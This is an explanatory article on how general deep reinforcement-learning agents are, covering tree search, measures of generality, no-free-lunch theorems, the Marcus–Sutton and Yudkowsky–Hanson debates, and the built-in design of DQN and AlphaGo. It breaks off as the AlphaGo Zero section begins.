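# How general deep reinforcement-learning agents are: the roles of network design, training cost and automated architecture search

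## Deep reinforcement learning and four meanings of generality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In deep reinforcement learning, the program stores what it learns in a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turns an input into an output. Since 2016, such programs have beaten leading professionals at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, and have also beaten a champion chess program. Developers built most of them for a single game, at great expense, and the program that plays one of these games cannot play the others.

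Researchers disagree about what causes this and how to fix it, partly because the word "general" covers at least four different abilities. Knowing how such a program learns helps to tell them apart.

### Agent, reward and value in a five-square game

In an example game, a corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5. A counter starts on square 2 and moves one square left or right each turn. Square 1 holds a coin worth 1 point and square 5 holds a coin worth 10. Every move subtracts 1 point from the score, and the game ends when the counter reaches a coin.

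The agent is the program that moves the counter. The environment is the corridor, with its rules and coins. Each turn, the agent receives an observation (the number of its square), picks an action (left or right) and gets back a reward, which is a single number. Stepping from square 2 to square 1 brings a reward of 0, because the coin adds 1 point and the move subtracts 1. Stepping from square 2 to square 3 brings −1. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action from what it observes. Always going right is a policy, and so is picking at random.

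The reward for the next move is a bad guide in this game, because it favours going left. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, and the value function is that sum seen from a given position:

V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

Here s is the position, the r's are the rewards from then on, and E is the average over any randomness. Under "always go right", square 4 has a value of 9, square 3 a value of 8 and square 2 a value of 7. Under "always go left", square 2 has a value of 0. So the agent should go right, even though the first two steps lose points. Many systems also multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below 1, so that rewards count for less the later they arrive.

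### The training loop

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle that most reinforcement-learning algorithms share. The agent observes the current state, takes an action, then observes the next state and the reward. The training program uses this experience to adjust the policy, the value estimates or both, and the cycle repeats. While it is learning, the agent usually takes some random actions, because otherwise it might never discover the larger coin.

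After each move, one common kind of update shifts the agent's value estimate for the square it left halfway towards a target, which is the reward it received plus its estimate for the square it reached. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the agent goes right three times. Its estimates for squares 2 and 3 fall to −0.5, because each of those moves earned a reward of −1 and led to a square still rated at 0. Its estimate for square 4 rises to 4.5, halfway to the 9 points it collected there. On a second trip, the move out of square 3 leads to a square now rated at 4.5, so the estimate for square 3 rises to 1.5. The coin's effect on the estimates spreads back one square per trip, and after enough trips they settle near 7, 8 and 9.

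Three estimates fit in a table, but chess and Go have far too many positions for that. Instead, a neural network takes the position as input and computes the value estimate, the probability of choosing each move, or both. Each update then changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because all positions share the same weights, a change made for one position also changes the output for others that the network treats as similar. An agent can therefore play sensibly in a position it has never encountered.

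### Networks, self-play and tree search

Which positions a network treats as similar depends partly on its architecture, meaning its layers, their connections and its input and output formats. Designers choose the architecture before training, and usually only the weights change afterwards. A convolutional network slides a small filter across a grid, using the same weights everywhere, so what it learns about a pattern in one corner also applies in the others. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next, which helps when the current observation is incomplete, as in StarCraft, where much of the map is hidden. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its own input, so the block only has to learn a correction, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. A transformer takes a sequence of items and computes, for each one, how much to draw on the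 others. It was designed for text, but it can also process a record of play written as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards. Real agents often combine these types. *Harnessing Pre-trained Generalist Agents for Software Engineering Tasks* (Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2023) describes IMPALA, an agent that passes its input through convolutional layers and then through a recurrent one. Each choice of architecture brings an inductive bias, an assumption that makes a learner favour some solutions before it sees any data.

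In a two-player game, the agent also needs an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which the agent plays against copies or past versions of itself. The opponent improves as the agent does, and nobody has to find human players for millions of games. The survey lists heavy computing requirements and the risk of settling on a mediocre strategy as weaknesses. Self-play can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest self can learn rock, then paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and end up back at rock. Drawing opponents from a pool of past versions is one way to reduce this problem.

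Monte Carlo tree search chooses a move by trying out continuations. Checking all of them is hopeless. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player roughly 180, so two moves by each side already make about 1.5 million sequences in chess and a billion in Go. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe a loop of four phases that runs until the time or computing budget is spent. The program walks down the tree of positions it has already examined (selection), adds a new position at the end (expansion), plays random moves from there until the game is over (simulation), and then updates the average result of every move along the path (backpropagation). During selection it usually takes the move with the highest value of

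Q(s,a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

where Q(s,a) is the average result of move a in position s so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s,a) is the number of times the program has tried the move there, and C sets how much it explores. With C at the usual starting value of √2, suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times with an average result of 0.6, and move B 20 times with an average of 0.5. Move A scores 0.94 and move B scores 1.18, so the program tries B next, even though A looks better so far.

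The search needs either the rules of the game or a learned model of them to determine which position follows each move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which replaces the random playout with a network's value estimate and also uses the network to decide which moves to focus on.

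### Four things "general" can mean

AlphaZero is general in the sense that Silver and colleagues used one algorithm and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. But they trained a separate instance for each game. The chess instance takes a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 and gives probabilities for 4,672 possible moves. The Go instance takes 17 grids of 19×19 and gives probabilities for 362 moves. The chess weights cannot play Go at all, because a Go position does not fit the network's input format. We can infer little from this mismatch about whether the middle layers of the chess network contain anything useful for playing Go.

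The learning recipe generalised there. This recipe consists of the update rule, settings and network design that designers fix before training. The table lists this kind of generality alongside three others.

| Meaning | What the agent or its designers bring to a task | Training on that task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe transfer | The same learning recipe, with fresh weights | Full training from scratch |
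| Many-task agent | One set of weights shared by many tasks | Yes, alongside the other tasks |
| Policy transfer | Weights trained on other tasks | None, or only a little |
| Learning efficiency | Anything, provided the designers did not foresee the task | As little as possible |

Much of the work on Atari games concerns recipe transfer. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, was introduced to test general competency. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) treats the challenge as exceeding a human benchmark on all 57 games with one algorithm and one set of hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers using Atari normally evaluate a policy on the exact environment it was trained on. High scores on all 57 games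 would therefore not show whether weights trained on Pong are useful in Breakout.

A many-task agent has to perform all its tasks with one set of weights. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines the goal as a single policy that receives the task as part of its input and earns a high expected reward averaged over environments and tasks. An agent can do well by this measure on its training tasks and fail at all others. The definition also admits 57 separate networks, one per game, with a switch that selects among them. The interesting cases are those in which learning one game helps with another.

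Policy transfer depends on how much extra training a test allows and on how much the new task differs from the training tasks. Kirk and colleagues reserve "zero-shot" for tests that allow no further training on the test environments and no data from them, whereas work on transfer learning generally allows some. A new level of a familiar game is a much smaller change than a different game. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that in transfer learning the new environment should lie outside the distribution of tasks that the agent trained on, so a new level alone is not enough. Kirk and colleagues also doubt that anyone can improve generalisation in all settings, since a change that helps in some could hurt in others.

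Learning efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to become good at a task its designers did not foresee. An agent that fails its first few attempts at a new game can still do well by this standard if it learns the game quickly. The task must be unforeseen because designers could otherwise build the solution into the agent. Comparing agents with people is also difficult, because someone who learns Breakout in ten minutes has already spent years watching objects bounce.

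### Measuring skill, experience and compute

Raw scores mean little across games, since one game pays out in single points and another in thousands. Researchers therefore often use the human-normalised score, for which *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) gives the formula:

(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference values. In Breakout, random play averages 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent with 16.1 points would get (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.4 / 28.8 = 0.5. In Pong, the references are −20.7 and 14.6, so an agent with a normalized score of 0.5 would lose by about three points.

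Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that the human reference scores may understate what people can do. Averages can also hide failure. An agent that scores 20 on one game and 0.1 on four others has a mean of about 4, which looks like four times human level. When researchers alter a game, the human reference may no longer apply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* keeps the original human scores for its altered games, though it acknowledges that the correct way would be to test people on the altered versions.

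The usual unit of experience is the environment step, one cycle of observing and acting. Atari papers often count video frames instead, and agents commonly repeat each action for four frames, so 200 million frames come to 50 million steps. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a decimal number. A fully connected network with a million weights uses about two million FLOP to process one input, because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition.

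An agent that learns from little experience can still need a lot of compute to train, because each environment step can involve a lot of computation. AlphaZero ran 800 search simulations for each move during training, so one step could involve hundreds of passes through the network.

### Three claims about what holds these systems back

One claim is that designers fit networks too closely to a single domain, and that this limits transfer. The claim is mainly about policy transfer, but it also applies to recipe transfer. For example, a network design that suits Go might learn badly when retrained on a card game. The claim is hard to test because a specialist agent tends to have both a specialised network and a specialised training history. Nouwou Mindom and colleagues write that agents trained from scratch on specific tasks generalise poorly to others, which is a complaint about training at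 least as much as about design. An agent trained only on chess would probably be hopeless at Go whatever its architecture. Separating the two explanations takes experiments that change the architecture and keep the training the same.

The claim about training cost mainly concerns recipe transfer. If every new task needs its own training run, the cost of a run limits how many tasks anyone attempts. Zhu warns that learning from scratch by trial and error may be prohibitively expensive, and therefore argues for agents that reuse earlier knowledge. The claim also involves learning efficiency, because an agent that needs fewer steps is usually cheaper to retrain. Cost affects policy transfer only indirectly. Cheaper training does not change what a finished agent can do in an unfamiliar game, although it might let developers train the next agent on a wider range of games.

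The most ambitious claim is that neural architecture search, an automated procedure that proposes, tests and selects network architectures, would move such systems toward general intelligence. Of the four meanings, learning efficiency is the closest to what people usually want from general intelligence, since it concerns tasks that nobody prepared the agent for. A search for the highest score on one game might select a network that is no better at learning anything else. The claim also depends on architecture being a large part of the problem. If these agents are narrow because their training is narrow, a better network will not make them much more general.

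## Theory and arguments about built-in structure

Mathematical proofs show that every learner must have some built-in assumptions, but not how many a general agent needs or how specific they should be. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions on this from the same game-playing programs.

### Why learning needs assumptions

David Wolpert proved the first no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, states the broad result that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same average performance on cases outside their training data.

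An example with three points in a row shows why. Each point is labelled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the labels of points 1 and 2 and has to predict the label of point 3. One learner, Same, predicts that point 3 has the same label as point 2, and another, Opposite, predicts the other label.

| Labels of points 1, 2 and 3 | Same predicts | Opposite predicts | Correct learner |
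| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | Same |
| 0 0 1 | 0 | 1 | Opposite |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 | Opposite |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | Same |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | 1 | Same |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 1 | Opposite |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | Opposite |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | Same |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases. No other rule would do better, because any pair of observed labels fits exactly two labellings, one with a 0 at point 3 and one with a 1, so any prediction is right in one of them and wrong in the other.

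The tie depends on giving all eight labellings equal weight. If the labels change at most once along the row, which excludes 010 and 101, Same is right in four of the remaining six cases and Opposite in two. Neither learner has changed, but Same now does better because its rule fits more of the labellings that remain.

Wolpert and William Macready proved a matching theorem for search, in which a program tries candidates one at a time and looks for a high score. Neural architecture search is one example, with networks as the candidates. The probability that a search algorithm A reaches a performance level φ is

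P(φ | A) = Σ P(f) · D(f, A, φ)

where the sum runs over all possible problems f, P(f) is the probability of facing problem f, and D is the probability that A reaches φ on that problem. Everything about the algorithm is in D and everything about the world is in P(f). A search algorithm therefore does well when its strengths match the problems that the world makes likely.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that when every problem in a finite set is equally likely, all search algorithms tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces a problem in the set. The six labellings above fail this condition because they include 001 but not 010. If the labels are scores and a program has found a 0 at point 1, it will find a 1 in two of the three remaining cases if it tries point 3 next, but in only one if it tries point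 2. Igel and Toussaint report that very few sets of problems meet the condition, and that the sets that matter in practice probably do not.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a similar case for learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no such short program, and at most about one in a thousand can be compressed by 11 bits or more. Real datasets compress well, so they are unlike random draws from all possible datasets.

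Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether convolutional networks designed for photographs could learn from data with no spatial structure. They reshaped tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and trained the networks on them. They then calculated guaranteed limits on the error rate for new cases, based on how far they could compress the trained networks. These limits accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. Even language models with random, untrained weights favoured simple sequences. These results count against the idea that an architecture designed for one domain contains only assumptions about that domain. However, the experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, and a network that learns an unfamiliar domain tolerably can still do much worse than a specialised one.

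Wolpert would accept that the world has structure but not that this refutes the theorems. A preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems are likely. Showing that some problems are more likely than others also does not identify the algorithm that suits them. The theorems therefore neither imply that every game needs its own network design nor guarantee that one design will work for all of them.

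People are specialised too. Chollet (2019) gives the example of route puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only over a limited range of tasks, and that measuring an AI system's generality makes no sense without first choosing a range of tasks.

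### Two formal measures of generality

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter take the opposite view and include every environment that a computer could simulate. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the observations, and this weighting benefits agents that do so.

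Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns 0 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one scores about 0.001. A mediocre learner that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores about 0.063.

Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. This learner takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it gets the higher score because it can exploit simple regularities in a huge number of environments where Deep Blue would achieve nothing.

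Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it from a large sample of simulated environments, using a computable substitute for K that also accounts for running time. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that the formula also works with a narrower set of environments. An average over Atari games could be such a measure, but it would depend heavily on who chose the games.

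Υ takes no account of how an agent came by its abilities. An agent that arrives with stored solutions to many simple environments can match one that works the solutions out quickly. Chollet's measure separates these two agents, because it defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill. Roughly, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

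and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Priors are the fraction of a solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the amount of new and relevant information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that is still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training. If that program also solves the test, the difficulty is 0 and the system gets no credit, however well it plays.

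For example, suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6 and a value of 1. A system that needs 0.3 of experience scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5, and one that needs 1.1 scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. Experience can exceed 1 because a slow learner may receive the same useful information many times before absorbing it, and each time is counted.

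Chollet applies this measure to the process that produces a player, so the "intelligent system" is the training algorithm and the finished network is its output. Applying it to AlphaZero would require knowing how much game-specific design and how many games the training algorithm needed, not just how well the trained network plays chess.

This is also why Chollet thinks developers can give a system skill without intelligence. They can build in the answers, as an engineer does by writing a program for a particular puzzle, or they can supply unlimited data. He imagines a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and treats each new situation like the nearest stored one. More data does not make the table generalise better, because the rule for what counts as "nearest" stays the same. Yet with enough stored situations it could play any video game well, since the game can generate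 as many as the developers want. He considers the deep-learning systems of 2019 to be similar. OpenAI Five, which beat top Dota 2 players after 45,000 years' worth of play, could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and members of the public found reliable ways to beat it within days.

The lookup table proves that high skill is possible with almost no ability to generalise, but a particular network may still have that ability, since it may learn regularities that a table cannot express. Chollet leaves this open and asks researchers to test for it directly. His ARC puzzles, and later the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, are attempts at such a test. Others find his definition of intelligence too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient skill acquisition as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole of it. Chollet's formula also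 has no term for compute, so by this measure AlphaZero's weakness is the millions of games it needed, regardless of how many processors it used.

### Marcus and Sutton on why the game-playing programs succeeded

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, learned Go from self-play without any human games. DeepMind described it as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, treats cognition as a function of four variables:

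cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in representations, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a cannot be zero. Marcus argues that AlphaGo Zero was far from this minimum, because its programmers supplied the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and the convolutional layers.

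Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with an Atari agent that DeepMind published in 2015, which had less built in. Its developers gave the Atari agent no game rules, and its only game-related inputs and outputs were the pixels, the score and the joystick actions. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which trained on rotated and reflected boards, it did not use a game's symmetries to produce extra training examples. It also had no tree search, which Marcus considers the most important difference. He suspects, without offering evidence, that DeepMind tried the Atari agent on Go, failed and did not report it. He reasons that if the Atari agent could not have mastered Go, some of AlphaGo Zero's strength must come from its additional structure.

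That conclusion is plausible, but the two systems differ in all these respects at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each addition contributed. The conclusion also concerns only skill at Go. Marcus separately argues that the Go program may transfer poorly, because its built-in features are so specific that someone might have to retrain it from scratch just to play on a different board or to try to lose. People can answer questions they were never trained on about a Go position, such as whether it is symmetrical.

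Marcus objects to structure that is specific to one game but wants more structure that is useful everywhere. His list of ten candidates includes representations of objects, places and causes, and a capacity to weigh costs against benefits. When he presented the list in a 2017 debate, the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus concedes that his case for general built-in structure is the weaker part of his argument, because he knows of no systematic attempt to find out which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many problems.

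He also predicted that a system that handled both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either existing system had. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) later learned both kinds of game with one method. It kept the tree search but learned its own model of what would happen next, so the search no longer needed the rules. This result gives some support to both sides, because MuZero handled a wider range of games with less game-specific knowledge but still relied on built-in search.

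In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, reads the same history as an argument for less built-in structure. He argues that the available compute hardly changes during a typical research project, so the easiest way to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the domain. Over a longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the others. Work on knowledge-based methods also takes time away from scalable ones and tends to make programs too complicated to benefit from more compute.

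His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use the special structure of the game, but Deep Blue won with massive search. In Go, he says, researchers first tried to avoid search by using human understanding, and succeeded much later by combining search with learning from self-play. He concludes that developers should build in only methods for discovering things, chiefly search and learning. They should leave out what people have already discovered, including ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries.

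Marcus and Sutton disagree partly about what counts as built-in structure. Marcus considers tree search innate structure, while Sutton considers it a general method, so both can use AlphaGo Zero as an example. Convolution fits Sutton's view less easily. He notes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but reusing the same weights everywhere on a grid is itself an assumption about space. Marcus regards it as the assumption that made deep learning work.

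In chess and Go, more compute can substitute for built-in knowledge because exact simulators let a developer generate more games. In a task with no simulator, more compute does not produce more real experience, so built-in knowledge may keep its advantage for much longer. Sutton's examples also each concern performance in a single field. They support the view that general methods give good recipe transfer, meaning that the same method can be retrained for different tasks, but they are not evidence that a program trained on one task will be useful on another or learn a new one quickly.

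### The Yudkowsky–Hanson exchange

AlphaGo Zero also revived an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. They had debated whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario nicknamed "foom". The answer depends largely on whether general ability comes from a few simple architectures or from many specialised parts that no single laboratory could produce.

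Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for simple architectures. It was stronger than earlier versions even though it discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and its design was simpler, with one network instead of two. In about two years, computer Go had gone from losing to professionals to being much stronger than them, without any system redesigning itself. Yudkowsky acknowledges that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which self-play is possible. But he argues that progress in Go should have looked different if adapting AI to each domain required many components from many companies.

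Hanson replied that computer science already had plenty of simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He argued that people solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, where the architecture matters less than the sheer amount of detail. In his view, the best evidence about how much complexity a broad and capable system needs is the complexity of existing ones, such as the human brain.

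Some readers thought Hanson was dismissing relevant evidence. One pointed out that earlier game programs had captured a game's structure with a complicated combination of parts, and that here a simpler design had replaced part of that combination. Another defended the idea of many parts by comparing the mind to a toolbox. No single tool can build a wardrobe, but a saw, drill and hammer together can be used to build one, along with many other things. In the same way, this reader argued, a system can be general without having a single general mechanism.

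Several readers also described what would change their minds:

- One who leaned towards Hanson would move towards Yudkowsky if scientists came to agree that the brain is simple and uniform, or if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaGo Zero was a single data point in such a trend. Another reader, who also counted image recognition and Atari, called it the third or fourth.
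- Someone asked for evidence against foom named networks that rewrite their own weights and architecture. If researchers worked hard on these and performance did not improve much, rapid self-improvement would look less likely.
- A reader unsure about the speed of progress wanted research on people. It would favour a fast takeoff if differences in ability at economically important tasks came mainly from learning by trial and error, and much less from drawing on accumulated culture.

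The evidence about complexity depends on how it is measured, and the only concrete measure suggested in the discussion was the size of the compiled program. By that measure, large language models are good evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Commenting under Yudkowsky's post about three years later, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that GPT-3 had used an ordinary transformer and a great deal of compute to beat many specialised algorithms without further training on their tasks. But GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it supports the claim that a simple architecture can achieve a lot, but not the claim that a system can discard accumulated human knowledge, as AlphaGo Zero did.

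In the same discussion, one commenter expected an AlphaGo-style program to do relatively badly at chess, where fast search and a simple count of the pieces already work well, and suggested that the best size for a chess program's neural network might be zero. Within two months AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, a leading conventional program. The commenter then estimated that AlphaZero had used about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, and that Stockfish would have won with the same advantage. Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020, which counts heavily against the forecast. The objection about hardware is still valid, because a match between programs with such different resources is a poor test of their designs.

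### Clune's case for automating the design

Even if Hanson is right that a general system needs a huge number of parts, people might not have to design them. Jeff Clune argued for this in his 2019 paper *AI-GAs*. He says most AI research follows a manual path, in which researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence and expect someone to assemble them later. Clune doubts that people can find all the pieces and make them work together. He proposes AI-generating algorithms, which would learn as much of the design as possible.

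Clune's proposal has three parts: a search for network architectures, a search for learning algorithms (the rules by which a network changes with experience), and the automatic generation of environments, so that agents keep meeting new challenges after they have mastered the old ones. Clune is optimistic for two main reasons. The first is that learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning once enough data and compute were available. The second is that evolution produced the human brain through a search process that involved no understanding of the result.

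Neural architecture search covers only the first of Clune's pillars, so his argument gives little support to the claim that architecture search alone would lead to general intelligence. A search that keeps the learning rule and the three games fixed leaves out most of his proposal.

An architecture search still needs a search space, a score and a budget, and each of these introduces a bias. Suppose a network has ten layers and each layer can be one of five types, which gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible networks. If self-attention, the operation at the centre of a transformer, is not among the five types, the search will never find a transformer. If the score is the result on Pong, the search will favour networks that suit Pong. With a budget of 1,000 trials, it can test only about one network in 10,000, and if each trial is short, it will favour networks that learn quickly at the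 start over ones that would eventually do better. The other two pillars have the same problem. Software that generates environments needs a format for describing them and a criterion for choosing which to keep.

Wolpert's theorems make this objection more precise. Researchers commonly select a learner by cross-validation: they hold back some of the data and keep the candidate that does best on it. Wolpert compares this with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate that does worst. Without an assumption about how the candidates relate to real-world problems, there is no mathematical reason to prefer cross-validation. Marcus makes the related point that evolution builds prior knowledge into organisms, so it cannot be an alternative to prior knowledge. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet to work with. Its success shows that a search can produce general intelligence,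 but not that researchers have enough time and computing power to run such a search.

Automated search can still be useful. A person who designs a network by hand also has a limited set of ideas, a target and a deadline, and a program may explore more widely. Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing among learning algorithms by cross-validation causes little overfitting, even with many candidates, and that the gains in accuracy quickly outweigh it. But this depends on new cases resembling the ones used to make the choice, and a task that the designers did not foresee may not resemble them.

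### What each position predicts

If Sutton is right, built-in domain knowledge should help less as compute grows, and eventually hurt. Marcus would expect performance to fall when developers remove tree search or convolution, and recipes that cover very different kinds of task to need more built-in structure. Results from a single compute budget could fit both views. To tell them apart, researchers would have to compare agents with and without the built-in structure at several budgets and see whether the gap closes.

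If an agent reaches high scores through huge amounts of practice, Chollet would expect it to do badly when the task changes in ways its training did not cover, and to need a lot of new practice to recover. This is compatible with Sutton's view, because more compute could keep improving how well agents play each game while they remain slow to learn the next one.

If Yudkowsky is right, AI systems should become able to handle a wider range of tasks while their designs stay simple or become simpler. Hanson's view implies that each large increase in range should bring many new specialised parts. Language models complicate this comparison because a simple network can learn a great deal of specialised detail from its training data.

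If Clune is right, searches that cover architectures, learning rules and environments together will eventually outperform human designers, even on tasks outside the search. The objection to his position implies that improvements will be largest on tasks similar to those used for scoring and will fade on unfamiliar ones. A fair test would run the automated search and a simple alternative, such as picking networks at random from the same search space, with equal compute, and then compare the best network from each on tasks that neither had used.

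## What designers built into the landmark game-playing systems

DeepMind published five agents between 2015 and 2019: DQN, AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each agent after AlphaGo dropped some of the game-specific knowledge that its predecessor had used. The parts that people still wrote by hand were mostly the network's input format for positions, its output format for moves, and the simulator that produces the games.

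### DQN

DQN (deep Q-network) is the 2015 Atari agent that Marcus contrasted with AlphaGo Zero. Its network takes the last four frames of the game, in greyscale and shrunk to 84×84 pixels, and passes them through three convolutional layers and a fully connected one. For each joystick action, it then outputs an estimate of the total reward that would follow, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN has no tree search, as Marcus noted, and it learned nothing from human play.

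DeepMind used the same network design and settings for 49 Atari games, but trained new weights for each. The games all ran on the same console and produced the same kind of picture, so nobody had to design a separate input format for each one. A few choices still assumed something about Atari games. The network received four frames at a time, which are enough to show which way a ball is moving but not which rooms the player has already visited. The designers also limited every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scoring, but this means the agent cannot learn that a 100-point target is worth more than a 10-point one. In games with a life counter, the training program treated each lost life as the end of a game.

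### AlphaGo

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. It contained far more knowledge of its game than DQN. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, list 48 input planes, each a 19×19 grid with one number per point on the board. Three planes mark the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points. Another 40 describe five quantities, with eight planes for each:

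- how many turns ago a player placed the stone
- how many liberties its group has (empty points next to it)
- how many stones a move would capture
- how many of the player's own stones the move would expose to capture
- how many liberties would remain after the move

Two more planes give the result of a small search for ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Another plane marks moves that are legal and do not fill the player's own eyes (the enclosed spaces that keep a group alive), and the last two planes are constant.

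AlphaGo also learned from human games. Its designers first trained a policy network to predict the moves strong amateurs played in 28.4 million positions, then improved it through self-play. They trained a separate value network on games generated by the improved version. The search used the original version, trained only on human moves, which worked better there even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

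To evaluate a position, the search gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout, a fast simulation of the rest of the game. The rollout policy relied on small patterns of stones and a few handwritten features. It picked a move in 2 microseconds, while the policy network took 3 milliseconds.

Tests at the time suggested that this knowledge was valuable. Silver and colleagues measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for every one lost. AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,177 without the rollouts. When the policy network received only the stones, their ages and a constant plane, AlphaGo won 34% of its games against the version with all 48 input planes.

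Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the rules, so each position has eight equivalent versions. The designers trained on all eight and, during the search, evaluated each position in a randomly chosen orientation. They did not force the convolutional filters to be symmetrical. Earlier work had shown that symmetrical filters hurt large networks because they can't detect asymmetrical patterns.

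### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero used none of AlphaGo's human games or rollouts and almost none of its input features. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network whose only inputs are the current and recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is. It outputs a probability for each move and a value for the position.

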